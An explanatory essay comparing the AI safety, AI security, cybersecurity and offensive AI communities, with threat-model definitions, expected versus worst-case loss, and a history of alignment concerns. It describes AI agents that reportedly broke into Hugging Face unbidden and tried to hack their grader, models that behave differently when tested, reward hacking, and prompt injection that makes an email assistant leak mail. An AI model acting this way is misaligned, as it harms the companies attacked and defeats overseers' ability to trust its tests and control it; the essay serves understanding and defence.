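# AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and offensive AI: how four communities overlap and where they conflict

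## The four communities and the questions that separate them

AI safety is the work of preventing harm that AI systems cause by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. AI security protects AI systems, their data and their weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model) from deliberate attack. Cybersecurity, the oldest and largest of the four fields, protects computers, networks and data of every kind from attackers. Offensive AI is the use of AI to carry out attacks, either with the target's permission, as a test, or without it.

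The four communities share vocabulary, employers and quite a few people. They disagree about many things, including whether a model should ever help with an attack and how to interpret the 2026 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into other companies' systems. Some of these disagreements are about facts, and others come from habits each community learned from its own colleagues and failures.

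### Communities of practice

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger coined the term "community of practice" while studying apprenticeship, where newcomers learn mostly from journeymen and more advanced apprentices. *Introduction to communities of practice* (Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner, 2015) defines such a community as people who share a concern for something they do and get better at it through regular contact. It needs a domain, which is a field of interest in which members have some competence. Its members must also form a community in the ordinary sense, helping one another and caring about their standing, and share a practice, which is a stock of tools, stories and ways of handling recurring problems. Claims processors at a large insurer may share a job title and do identical work, but they don't form a community of practice if they never talk. The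 Impressionists did form one, since they met in cafés to discuss the style they were inventing, even though they often painted alone.

The four fields fit this description to different degrees. Cybersecurity is too big for its members to learn from each other directly, and is probably better seen as a cluster of communities (incident responders, malware analysts, cryptographers) that share venues and a language. Offensive AI is much smaller, with a dedicated conference that first met in October 2025. Both can be described this way because communities of practice can be tiny or global. Most people belong to several, as core members of some and peripheral members of others.

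### Who they are and what they do all day

People in AI safety want to protect humans from AI systems, and many of them are concerned with humanity as a whole. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, though they argue that its own researchers often think and talk about it in ways that don't fit this description. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field took shape in the mid-2010s with a focus on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

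Alignment differs from safety because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone, as Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Her example is a self-driving car. The makers want the car to get into the right lane before a turn, which is a requirement. A safety rule says the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver brake or swerve by more than a set amount. Engineers have to work out this rule separately, by asking what could go wrong while the car meets its requirement.

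Much AI safety research happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers at AI companies, and at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, who evaluate new models, study their inner workings and look for signs that models scheme against the people who train them. Many publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, where colleagues respond within days. They do so partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how the community's ideas spread through career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

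*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats the same ethnography's concern that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. Transformer, whose main funder also funds much of the field, makes a similar complaint.

AI security specialists protect the AI system from people. They attack models, usually their own or a client's, and build defences against the weaknesses they find. Several of their terms recur in arguments between the four communities. A guardrail is training or a filter that makes a model refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input, normally typed by the user, that gets the model to do what its guardrails forbid. Prompt injection usually involves a third party, who hides instructions in a web page, document or e-mail that the model reads and then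 follows against its user's interest. Authors do not always distinguish the last two terms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), for example, uses "prompt injection" for an attack that gets a model past its own safety filters.

The field has an academic wing and a practical one. Academics go to meetings such as IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that met in Munich in March 2026, or AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), held in Taipei alongside a general computer security conference. That was the workshop's 18th meeting, so the field is much older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Practitioners have newer venues. [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026), for a conference in San Francisco in October, sorted talks into building secure AI, breaking it, operating it, governing it and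 training it, and excluded "theoretical attacks with no practical validation".

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks deals with evasion, in which someone crafts an input that causes the model to make an error, while practitioners worry most about poisoning (tampering with training data) and theft of the model. It also reports that many practitioners know little about securing machine learning.

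Cybersecurity workers protect the systems their employer runs. They install patches, control who can access each system, watch logs for intruders and clean up when one gets in. Some are penetration testers, whom companies pay to break in and report how they did it. The field's academic venues are decades old, and many cybersecurity workers also meet at training events such as those of SANS, a company that runs courses and hacking tournaments. For them, AI is one more thing to defend. SANS now offers a course on penetration testing of AI systems, and IEEE has announced a workshop on the security of AI agents for its 48th Symposium on Security and Privacy, in Montreal in May 2027, alongside workshops on older specialities such as language-theoretic security.

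Members of the offensive AI community build machines that attack, so the community is harder to describe by what it protects. They write agents that search software for flaws, speed up the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and automate parts of an intrusion. Offensive AI Con's *Call for Speakers* (2026), for an October meeting in Oceanside, California, asked for working code, system designs and measured results. The topics ranged from finding vulnerabilities to identifying targets "both cyber and kinetic", which includes military work. Attendance is by invitation, and speakers can mark their talks confidential. In *Offensive AI Con* (2025), the security researcher Dave Aitel wrote that the first conference impressed him and that he thought people listen more closely when nobody is recording. He also worried that so many closed conferences shut out people who are not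 yet established.

The protective case for this work is that attackers will have hacking agents anyway. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that studying these agents early shows defenders what is coming, and that an agent that finds flaws on its own can also help get them patched sooner.

### Three questions

What a group works on depends less on its name than on how it answers three questions.

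| Community | Which harm does it work on? | Does it assume an attacker? | Is AI target, tool or source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Harm to people from what AI systems do | Not necessarily; accidents and unintended goals count, as well as misuse | Source; also a tool, in cases of misuse |
| AI security | Theft, corruption or hijacking of AI systems | Yes | Target |
| Cybersecurity | Loss of, or damage to, computers, networks and data | Yes | AI need not be involved; it may be target or tool |
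| Offensive AI | Break-ins, which members rehearse or carry out | Yes, and members play the part | Tool |

Khlaaf answers the first question by the direction of harm. Safety work prevents a system from harming its surroundings, while security work protects the system from outside harm. Cisco (2025), the network equipment maker, makes roughly the same distinction in its framework. It defines AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability and integrity, and AI safety as keeping their behaviour in line with human values and ethics. The company adds that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently. This is a fair point, since "AI security" alone has three competing meanings in current use.

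Lin and colleagues instead base the distinction on the second question, defining safety as concerned with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. This matters in practice because an engineer plans for expected loss when working on safety and for the worst loss an opponent can cause when working on security. Some institutions enforce the distinction. USENIX, which runs one of the main academic security conferences, requires every paper on the security of machine learning to include a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. A paper about making a model robust to noisy data, with no adversary, is out of scope, and the organisers reject out-of-scope papers without review. An AI safety researcher might reasonably consider the same paper useful.

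The USENIX rules also show how cybersecurity people handle the third question. A paper that uses a language model to detect phishing websites goes under web security, and one that uses a language model for penetration testing goes under systems security. A paper goes under machine learning security only if the model itself is under attack, as in a study of prompt injection. On this view, using AI as a tool does not create a new field, whereas the organisers of an offensive AI conference believe more or less the opposite.

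### Schneier's three prepositions, and two senses of "offensive AI"

Others have divided the same subject without reference to communities. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) split it into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI in *AI Security*, a post written in November after the San Francisco conference. He urged researchers to know which one they are working on but did not define the three. The US standards body NIST had already made a very similar division in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines open for comment until January 2026. Its focus areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting cyberattacks that use AI.

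Under this scheme, security of AI belongs to the AI security community. Security with AI is cybersecurity with better tools, including AI used for authorised attacks on one's own systems. Security from AI is the hardest to assign to one community. It covers defence against criminals who use models, but it could also cover defence against a model that attacks without being told to, which AI safety researchers regard as their subject. The scheme is useful for sorting defensive work, but it mostly leaves out harm from AI systems that doesn't involve security, which is a large part of the job for many AI safety researchers.

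Authors use "offensive AI" in two senses. The narrow sense covers only attacks that use AI. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) defines it as AI used to attack assets other than AI. The wide sense also includes attacks on AI. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) covers both offence against AI, which includes poisoned training data and malicious prompts, and offence using AI, which includes phishing, deepfakes and misinformation. *Graph of Effort* reports the same two-part grouping from an earlier survey by Mirsky and colleagues, but leaves attacks on AI out of its own scope. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) extends the term further, to any AI system designed or used to attack or disrupt systems and societies, including autonomous weapons.

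If "offensive AI" includes attacks on AI models, a researcher who tests prompt injections works in both offensive AI and AI security, and the two communities are hard to tell apart. People who gather under the name mostly seem to use it in a narrower sense, since none of the topics that Offensive AI Con listed for 2026 is an attack on a model.

### Six cases

A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug because its training data were poor belongs in the AI safety row. AI is the source of the harm, the harm falls on a person, and there is no attacker. Lin and colleagues use wrong medical advice as their example of this row. If someone had tampered with the training data to produce the error, the patient would suffer the same harm, but the investigation would belong to AI security.

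In the next case, an assistant that manages someone's email opens a message whose hidden text makes it forward private correspondence to a stranger. This is prompt injection, and it belongs to AI security because an attacker is targeting an AI system. AI safety has a weaker claim here. Lin and colleagues suggest that an overly trusting model, one whose objectives are slightly off, is easier to manipulate this way, which would make the attack partly a symptom of poor alignment.

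Criminals who ask a model to write an exploit are using AI as a tool, against a victim who may own no AI at all. Their method is that of offensive AI, and a penetration tester with a signed contract might type the same request, but the criminals have no permission. Defending the victim is cybersecurity work. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adopted a definition of AI safety that covers misuse, so this is also a safety problem. The two tests for telling safety from security give different answers here. Under Khlaaf's test of direction, preventing the harm is safety work because the harm runs outward from the AI system. Under the test of intent, it is security work because the harm is deliberate. Lin and colleagues give a nearly identical case, an attacker who gets a model to produce malicious code, as a prime example of a security problem.

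Theft of a model's weights is simpler. It belongs to AI security because there is an attacker and the target is AI. The thief may well get in with a stolen password or a bribed employee, so a cybersecurity team using its ordinary methods could be the first to notice. AI safety researchers also care about the theft, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its guardrails.

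In the fifth case, an intruder exploits a vulnerability in third-party software to reach the customer records of a company that runs it. AI plays no part, so this is purely a cybersecurity case. That remains true if the company makes AI models, as long as the intruder took customer records and left the models alone. Journalists may well still call such a breach an AI security incident.

An AI agent that breaks into a company without any human telling it to does not fit in any single row of the table. Something close to this happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm belongs in the cybersecurity row, since an outsider got into somebody's servers. The question about the attacker has no good answer, because there may have been nobody who intended the attack. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders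 as examples of adversaries, all of them people or groups of people. Their definition of safety covers unintended harm, but unlike the chatbot that gave the wrong dose, an agent that looks for a flaw and exploits it has not simply made a mistake. On the third question, AI is both the tool of the break-in, as in offensive AI, and its source, as in AI safety.

Part of the problem is that the categories predate AI that can carry out attacks autonomously. The survey by Mirsky and colleagues (2021, revised 2023) identified 33 offensive uses of AI but, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), concluded that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision. Anyone defining categories at that time could assume that a person was behind every attack.

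How the case is classified also depends on whose system one is looking at. In Khlaaf's terms, it is a safety failure for the agent's developer, whose system harmed its surroundings, and a security failure for the company the agent broke into, whose system was harmed by its surroundings. Schneier's "security from AI" would cover the case, but it covers the criminals with their exploit just as well. That may be good enough for the victim, whose security team has to close the hole and evict the intruder whether or not a person sent it. The developer needs to know whether someone ordered the attack. If a customer did, the remedy might be a stricter guardrail or a closed account. If nobody did, the developer has to ask why the model attacked, which is a question about alignment, and why it could reach another company's servers, which is a question about containment, or keeping an AI system inside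 the environment and permissions its operators gave it.

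## What changes when there is an attacker

Some tools that protect against accidents fail completely against an attacker. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to what he receives, and if noise has changed the message, his result will almost certainly differ from the checksum. But if an attacker, Eve, has tapped the line, she can substitute her own message and attach the correct checksum for it. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the message. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she can't produce a code that Bob will accept.

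Lin and colleagues conclude that safety and security are separate disciplines with separate tools. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It is secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters anything without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it).

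On their account, a security problem needs an asset worth having, an adversary who wants to take or damage it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary do so. Lin, presenting the work in October 2025, added that security would be unnecessary in a world without malicious intent. Safety would still be necessary, because hardware would fail and training data would contain mistakes.

### An older division of labour

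Engineers distinguished safety from security decades before anyone applied the distinction to chatbots. In *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1993) described safety engineering and computer security as separate traditions. Safety engineers started from a hazard, such as a fire, and worked backwards to its possible causes. Security engineers put all access to data under the control of a kernel, a piece of software small enough to check thoroughly.

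One of Rushby's examples shows how a safety engineer thinks. A program that protects a nuclear reactor must compare several readings with their limits and shut the reactor down if certain combinations are too high. The obvious design starts with every reading marked normal and flags the bad ones. If that program stalls halfway, it may miss a dangerous reading. The safer design starts with every reading flagged as dangerous and clears them one at a time, so a stall can only cause an unnecessary shutdown. But this design does not protect against a saboteur who feeds the program false readings that look normal, because the program will work as designed and clear them all.

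Security engineers, conversely, did not use hazard analysis at all, as far as Rushby knew, and he suspected that they should. He cited a weapons system that required many independent secret codes before release. Its designers put the probability of accidental authorisation below 1 in 2⁴²⁹, a number with about 130 digits. But they had written the code comparison in a way that would have let a single stuck bit in the processor make every code pass.

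People disagreed early on about what separated the safety and security traditions. Burns, McDermid and Dobson, in a 1992 paper quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), distinguished them by the kind of harm a failure causes. In their scheme, a safety failure can do absolute harm, while a security failure does only relative harm. A death is presumably absolute harm. A company whose trade secret leaks suffers relative harm, because it still has the secret but is worse off relative to its rivals.

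In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions of safety and security from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They sorted the definitions by whether harm runs from the system to its environment or the other way, and by whether its cause is malicious or accidental. Khlaaf's test for AI uses the direction of harm, and Lin and colleagues' test uses intent, so part of today's argument about AI repeats an earlier one among infrastructure engineers.

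Nuclear power went furthest in separating safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes how negotiators and treaties handled nuclear safety (preventing accidents) separately from nuclear security (stopping malicious people). As a result, laws and information-sharing practices diverged, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more closely.

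According to *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (Paul, 2015), safety engineering in other industries traditionally did not consider deliberate attacks, but this changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI now covers milder harms and new kinds of harm compared with its use in safety science. Lin and colleagues' definition is narrow by comparison, since it excludes deliberate misuse.

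### What each discipline protects, and from whom

Qi and colleagues compare AI safety and AI security along four dimensions: the objective of protection, the threat model, the framing of the problem, and governance, including liability. They worry that a policymaker who hears "AI safety" may leave attackers out, while the researcher who used the term assumed everyone would include them. They do not insist on particular definitions.

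Like Khlaaf, they distinguish the objectives of safety and security by the direction of harm. Security protects the system itself, so a security researcher may treat a guardrail as an asset in its own right and count any bypass as a failure, even if the model then says nothing very dangerous. This is one source of the dispute over whether jailbreaks matter.

Safety and security call for different evidence. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), whose title uses the Chinese word for both safety and security, lists failure rates and hazard coverage as typical evidence for safety. Its list for security includes threat coverage and proof that the defender has blocked particular routes of attack. A security reviewer can learn very little about those routes from a low failure rate.

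Qi and colleagues' second dimension is the threat model. Much safety work assumes no adversary and looks for faults that arise in development or use, such as a badly specified objective or a situation that the training data did not cover. Qi and colleagues complain that AI developers have neglected attackers in their published reports. In the report on Meta's Llama 2, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses was in a discussion of AI security. Counting words is a crude method, but style alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of about sixty to one.

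### Average loss and worst loss

The third dimension, problem framing, is where an attacker changes the mathematics. Let *x* be an input to an AI system, such as a prompt, and let θ stand for everything the developer can adjust, including the model's weights and its filters. The loss *L*(θ, *x*) is a number that measures how bad the result is when the system θ receives the input *x*. Finally, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an input drawn from ordinary use is *x*. A safety engineer chooses θ to make the expected loss *R* as small as possible:

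*R*(θ) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *L*(θ, *x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

The symbol Σ means "add up", so *R* is an average in which common inputs count for more than rare ones. A security engineer needs one more symbol, *A*, for the set of inputs that an attacker is able to submit. The quantity to minimise is then the worst-case loss *W*:

*W*(θ) = max *L*(θ, *x*), over all inputs *x* in *A*.

Here "max" means the single largest loss. Qi and colleagues call this a minimax game, because the defender tries to minimise the loss that the attacker tries to maximise. The second formula omits the probability *p*(*x*), because how rarely ordinary users type a prompt does not matter if an attacker can choose to type it.

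Suppose a chatbot fails on one ordinary prompt in a million. If each failure counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, *R* is 0.000001. A chatbot that handles ten million ordinary prompts a day will then fail ten times a day on average, and if the prompts are independent of one another, the number of failures will fall between four and seventeen on nearly every day. The company can therefore estimate the loss from ten failures a day, decide whether it is tolerable, and notice if the number starts to climb.

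*W*, however, is 1, its maximum. Somebody who knows a prompt that triggers the failure can send it a thousand times and get a thousand failures, assuming the model responds the same way each time. Qi and colleagues also point out that an attacker who controls the route to a failure may cause it every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times.

Now suppose the developer retrains the model and removes the triggers behind nine tenths of these failures. Ordinary users now see about one failure a day instead of ten, a large improvement in safety. *W* is still 1, because the attacker can still reach at least one trigger. Finding it may take longer, which can matter a great deal in practice, but the formula doesn't include that extra time.

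The average failure rate can also change quickly, even when the model stays the same. If someone posts a working attack prompt on a forum, and copies of it make up one in every thousand of the next day's ten million prompts, the chatbot fails about ten thousand times. Qi and colleagues describe accidental risks as fairly stable once engineers have identified them, with occasional surprises, whereas attackers keep changing their methods in response to defenses. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to future attacks.

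Testing differs for the same reason. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about three million randomly drawn prompts with no failures. A popular chatbot receives that many in a few hours. Rushby gives a similar result for critical software: after *n* hours without failure, and with no other reason for confidence, the chance of surviving another *n* hours is only 50%. But a random sample of any realistic size is nearly useless for finding the worst case. The tester has to search for the failure as an attacker would, using knowledge of how the system works.

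Both formulas are idealisations, and neither field always follows its own. Some designers of fault-tolerant computers assume that a broken component may do anything, even send contradictory signals to different neighbours. They plan for the worst case even though there is no attacker, and this can reduce the number of faults the computer can survive. In Rushby's example, a computer with four redundant units can survive one fault of any kind if its designers plan for arbitrary behaviour, or three faults if they plan only for units that stop working and every fault is of that kind.

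Security researchers also use averages. Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, finds the small change to each training example that would most increase the classifier's error, then minimises the average error on the changed examples. The presence of an attacker shifts the emphasis towards the worst case, *W*, and so does the risk of a terrible enough accident.

### Good safety, poor security

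Guardrails in language models mostly come from the first formula. A developer collects a large set of forbidden requests, many of them from red teaming (attacking a system with permission in order to test it), and fine-tunes the model to make it less likely to comply with them. In Qi and colleagues' terms, this minimises risk over a fixed distribution, represented by the collected examples. It works on people who ask plainly and on innocent conversations that drift somewhere harmful, but a determined attacker words the request in a way that the training examples did not cover.

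Qi and colleagues think a guardrail that reduces accidental harm improves safety, even if every competent attacker can get around it. Critics who take each new jailbreak as proof that guardrails don't work, as some do, are in their view confusing whether a guardrail stops attackers with whether it reduces accidents. They point to a precedent in image recognition, where Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence attackers could already bypass still made a classifier noticeably better at handling ordinary image corruption. A company that judged the defence only by whether attackers could beat it would have lost that improvement.

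Watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated text, help honest people recognise machine-written text. They probably cannot work perfectly against an attacker, because, at least in theory, every watermarked document has an unwatermarked version with the same meaning. Qi and colleagues warn that legislators may write rules suited to honest users and expect them to work against attackers too.

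The two kinds of claim also differ in whether a single counterexample can refute them. "This system fails fewer than twenty times in ten million prompts" is a claim about a rate, so it can still be true after one failure, or ten. But one successful attempt is enough to refute "Nobody with ordinary access can get past this filter", because that claim covers every possible attempt. AI security researchers have refuted many published defences this way, often with a single adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for the particular defence.

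This contrast has limits. An attack refutes a security claim only if it stays within the stated threat model, so the defender may reply that the claim excluded the access the attacker had. And one accident can discredit a safety claim if the promised rate was low enough. If the operator of a new reactor design promised one meltdown in a million years and had one in the first decade, few people would believe it was bad luck.

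Safety and security also differ in when work can stop. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that safety engineers can stop once the remaining risk is one that society tolerates, at least until conditions change. In British practice, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", according to Menon and Vidalis, who study safety and security at the University of Hertfordshire. Singhal sees no such stopping point against an opponent who adapts, only criteria that the system's owner chooses.

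A developer cannot always improve *W* and *R* at once. Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to attack, which raises *R*, but often less accurate on ordinary images, which lowers *W*. That could be a bad trade-off for a hospital classifier, where attacks on individual images may be rare and ordinary errors are common. Lin and colleagues identify openness as another conflict, because a transparent model is easier for engineers to debug and for attackers to study.

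### Curious users

The distinction is clearest when the user is either careless or malicious, but many users are neither. Qi and colleagues concede that there is a grey area in which casual users send adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. The users who provoked it were trying to make it misbehave, but many of them did so only for amusement.

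Tay is hard to classify by intent. Lin's talk replaces the sharp line with a spectrum that runs from hardware failure through design flaws, negligence and the exploitation of known bugs to targeted attack. The spectrum is more realistic, but an engineer can't use it to decide which tools to apply to cases in the middle.

The formulas are more help. People who play with a chatbot try prompts they expect to work and copy what worked for others, which is neither a random sample of ordinary prompts nor a search of everything in *A*. A designer who anticipates this can change *p*(*x*) to include these prompts, which makes it a safety problem with a more realistic set of users. Under the international safety standard that Singhal cites, designers should already anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and mischief towards a public chatbot is easy to foresee. This approach doesn't work for a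 patient expert, whose next attempt depends on how the last one failed. How hard someone searches for a failure therefore seems to be a better guide to which method to use than whether they mean harm.

### When a break-in causes an accident

An attack on a system often harms people outside it. Zhao gives the examples of a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes and one that makes a medical device deliver the wrong dose. Qi and colleagues divide such cases into steps: an adversary breaks the system's security, the system behaves abnormally, and this causes the kind of injury that safety work exists to prevent. Security is therefore often a precondition for safety.

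Zhao describes how an attacker can invalidate an otherwise sound safety argument. The makers of a self-driving car show that it has a safeguard for every hazard they have identified. An attacker then installs a false software update that changes one of the thresholds in the car's perception system. The engineers may have analysed every accidental hazard correctly, but their conclusion no longer holds. A reviewer who thinks only of accidents might ask for a longer list of hazards instead of the missing evidence about how the car checks its updates.

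Backup systems are vulnerable for a related reason. If two systems each fail on one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. Menon and Vidalis note that a security breach may disable the backup. If an intruder can reach both systems, the failures are no longer independent and the calculation no longer holds.

Safety measures can also weaken security. Zhao mentions remote diagnostic connections and emergency maintenance passwords, which engineers add to deal with faults quickly but which also give an intruder another way in. Lin and colleagues observe that an AI system's emergency shutdown needs its own protection, since anyone who can tamper with it controls the last line of defence.

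Safety and security are still separate disciplines. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats security failures as a frequent cause of safety harms, but notes that safety also covers harm without an adversary, such as coordination errors between agents. A perfectly secure agent can still misunderstand its instructions and delete the wrong files. Zhao favours Johnson and Kelly's arrangement, in which safety and security teams do their own analyses and exchange results through an agreed procedure. This seems sensible, since the same incident can need both kinds of expertise at different steps.

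### When the system is the opponent

The adversary in all of these cases is a person, but it could also be the model itself. A model might behave well when it detects a test and differently afterwards, or find ways around each new restriction its developer imposes. This is a safety problem by both direction and intent, provided that "unintended" means unintended by any human. But average loss is the wrong measure, because a failure rate from testing means little if the model acts differently during tests, and a restriction that stops past behaviour may fail against a model that looks for alternatives. The developer needs the second formula, with *A* now standing for the actions open to the model.

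In 2024, Qi and colleagues discussed this case only briefly, listing loss of control among the problems that safety researchers study mostly without an adversary and calling the risk speculative. That view looks dated after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The case also exposes a weakness in treating the dimensions as a package, because an AI that resists control combines the objective of safety with the mathematics of security. The argument for treating models as opponents depends on that combination.

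Singhal, writing in November 2026, believes that AI companies have already switched from safety to security without admitting it. Their frontier safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, treat a model that deceives its developer or evades oversight as a breach. In computer security, a breach is any entry into a state that the owner's policy forbids. Singhal concludes that the frameworks make one component secure but do not establish that society is safe. He compares this to locking a gun in a cabinet, which makes the gun secure. A society is safe from guns only if people do not fire them at one another, and that depends on laws, training and norms.

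He is right that watching the model alone cannot show that the whole system, including its users, poses a tolerable risk. But his line between safety and security depends partly on who writes the standard and how much of the system it covers, so an aircraft maker's own limit on metal fatigue in a wing would look rather like security. Most engineers would call it safety, because metal does not look for a way around the limit. Whether a given model does is an empirical question. A developer who wrongly assumes that it does wastes money on restrictions, while one who wrongly assumes that it doesn't relies on test results that the model has made misleading.

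## Why AI safety researchers treat the AI itself as the danger

The worry that an AI might work against its own developers is older than the research field that now studies it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, finds the basic story in mailing lists, white papers and two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI improves itself very quickly and ends up with aims that nobody chose. Keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to reach those aims, so by default the AI drives humanity extinct, though without malice. Nobody could test this at the time because no AI system was close to having these abilities.

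Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, debated the danger with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before he worked in technology. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, links to a 62-page record of that debate. In 2016 Amodei and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave the field a more practical subject. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dirt, or switch off its own vision because it earns a reward for seeing no mess. The second failure is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the job. "Concrete Problems" lists security and deliberate abuse as related problems but does not address them. It also suggests that researchers can make progress on accidents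 without discussing extreme scenarios.

The field was still tiny. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, brought attackers back into AI safety research. Its agenda included inputs designed to fool a model, backdoors planted through the training data, and the use of machine learning to defend computer networks. The first two could also count as AI security, and the third as cybersecurity. Misuse and loss of control then became the field's main concerns. When Amodei listed the main risks of AI in September 2026, he named losing control of AI systems, people misusing them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Some critics complain that the field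 has redefined "safety" in the process.

Others suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or to shut out competitors. By Alexander's dates, though, Amodei gave the warning before he had a company to promote. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, which Alexander also cites, shows that the worry extends well beyond the companies. Of the 1,580 researchers surveyed, all of whom had presented at large AI conferences and most of whom were academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

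### What developers cannot check

The case for treating a model as a possible opponent starts with how developers train it. They reward behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers teach a model to program by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. They can see the code and the scores but not the model's aim. A model that aims to write correct code and one that aims only to pass the tests will earn about the same reward until one of them comes across a flaw in the tests that lets incorrect code pass.

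Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, divides the alignment problem into two parts in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Outer alignment, as he uses the term, is the problem of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. As long as a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, developers can correct the fault and try again. They lose that ability once the work is too complex for anyone to follow. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check.

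Hubinger thought that most models of late 2025 were "pretty well aligned", but he worried that misalignment would become harder to detect. The failures so far had been easy to detect because models wrote out their misaligned reasoning and researchers could provoke it with invented scenarios. He expects later models to hide misalignment better, partly because models are already improving at recognising tests.

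His other reason concerns the characters a language model can play, which include an AI from fiction and the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. Training selects against the superintelligence character while the model is too weak to play it well, but may select for it, including a version with bad aims, once the model is stronger. Hubinger attributes blackmail and similar melodramatic behavior to the fictional character, which he considers much less dangerous.

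He thinks the most likely threat comes from training AI on long tasks, such as running a business. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would favour models that gather resources and influence and keep themselves running, because doing so helps with almost any long-term goal. A model with a stable goal of its own would also have a reason to behave well during training, since training would change that goal if it behaved badly. If it behaved perfectly for this reason, the rewards would no longer push its goal in any direction.

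In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to misaligned characters and 5–10% to misalignment that arises from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To his credit, he had cut the pre-training estimate to 1–5% by late 2025, because much larger models trained only to predict text still behaved like predictors. But he had barely any evidence on the route that worried him most, since companies were doing little training on long real-world tasks.

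### An opponent inside the organisation

A capable model with the wrong aim may treat a restriction as an obstacle and look for a gap in it, much as an intruder would, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) interprets the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, whose causes are still in dispute, in roughly this way. It describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. The attempt to hack the grader connects break-ins with reward hacking, because a model that aims at a high score can use a flaw in the scoring system or a flaw in somebody's server to get it.

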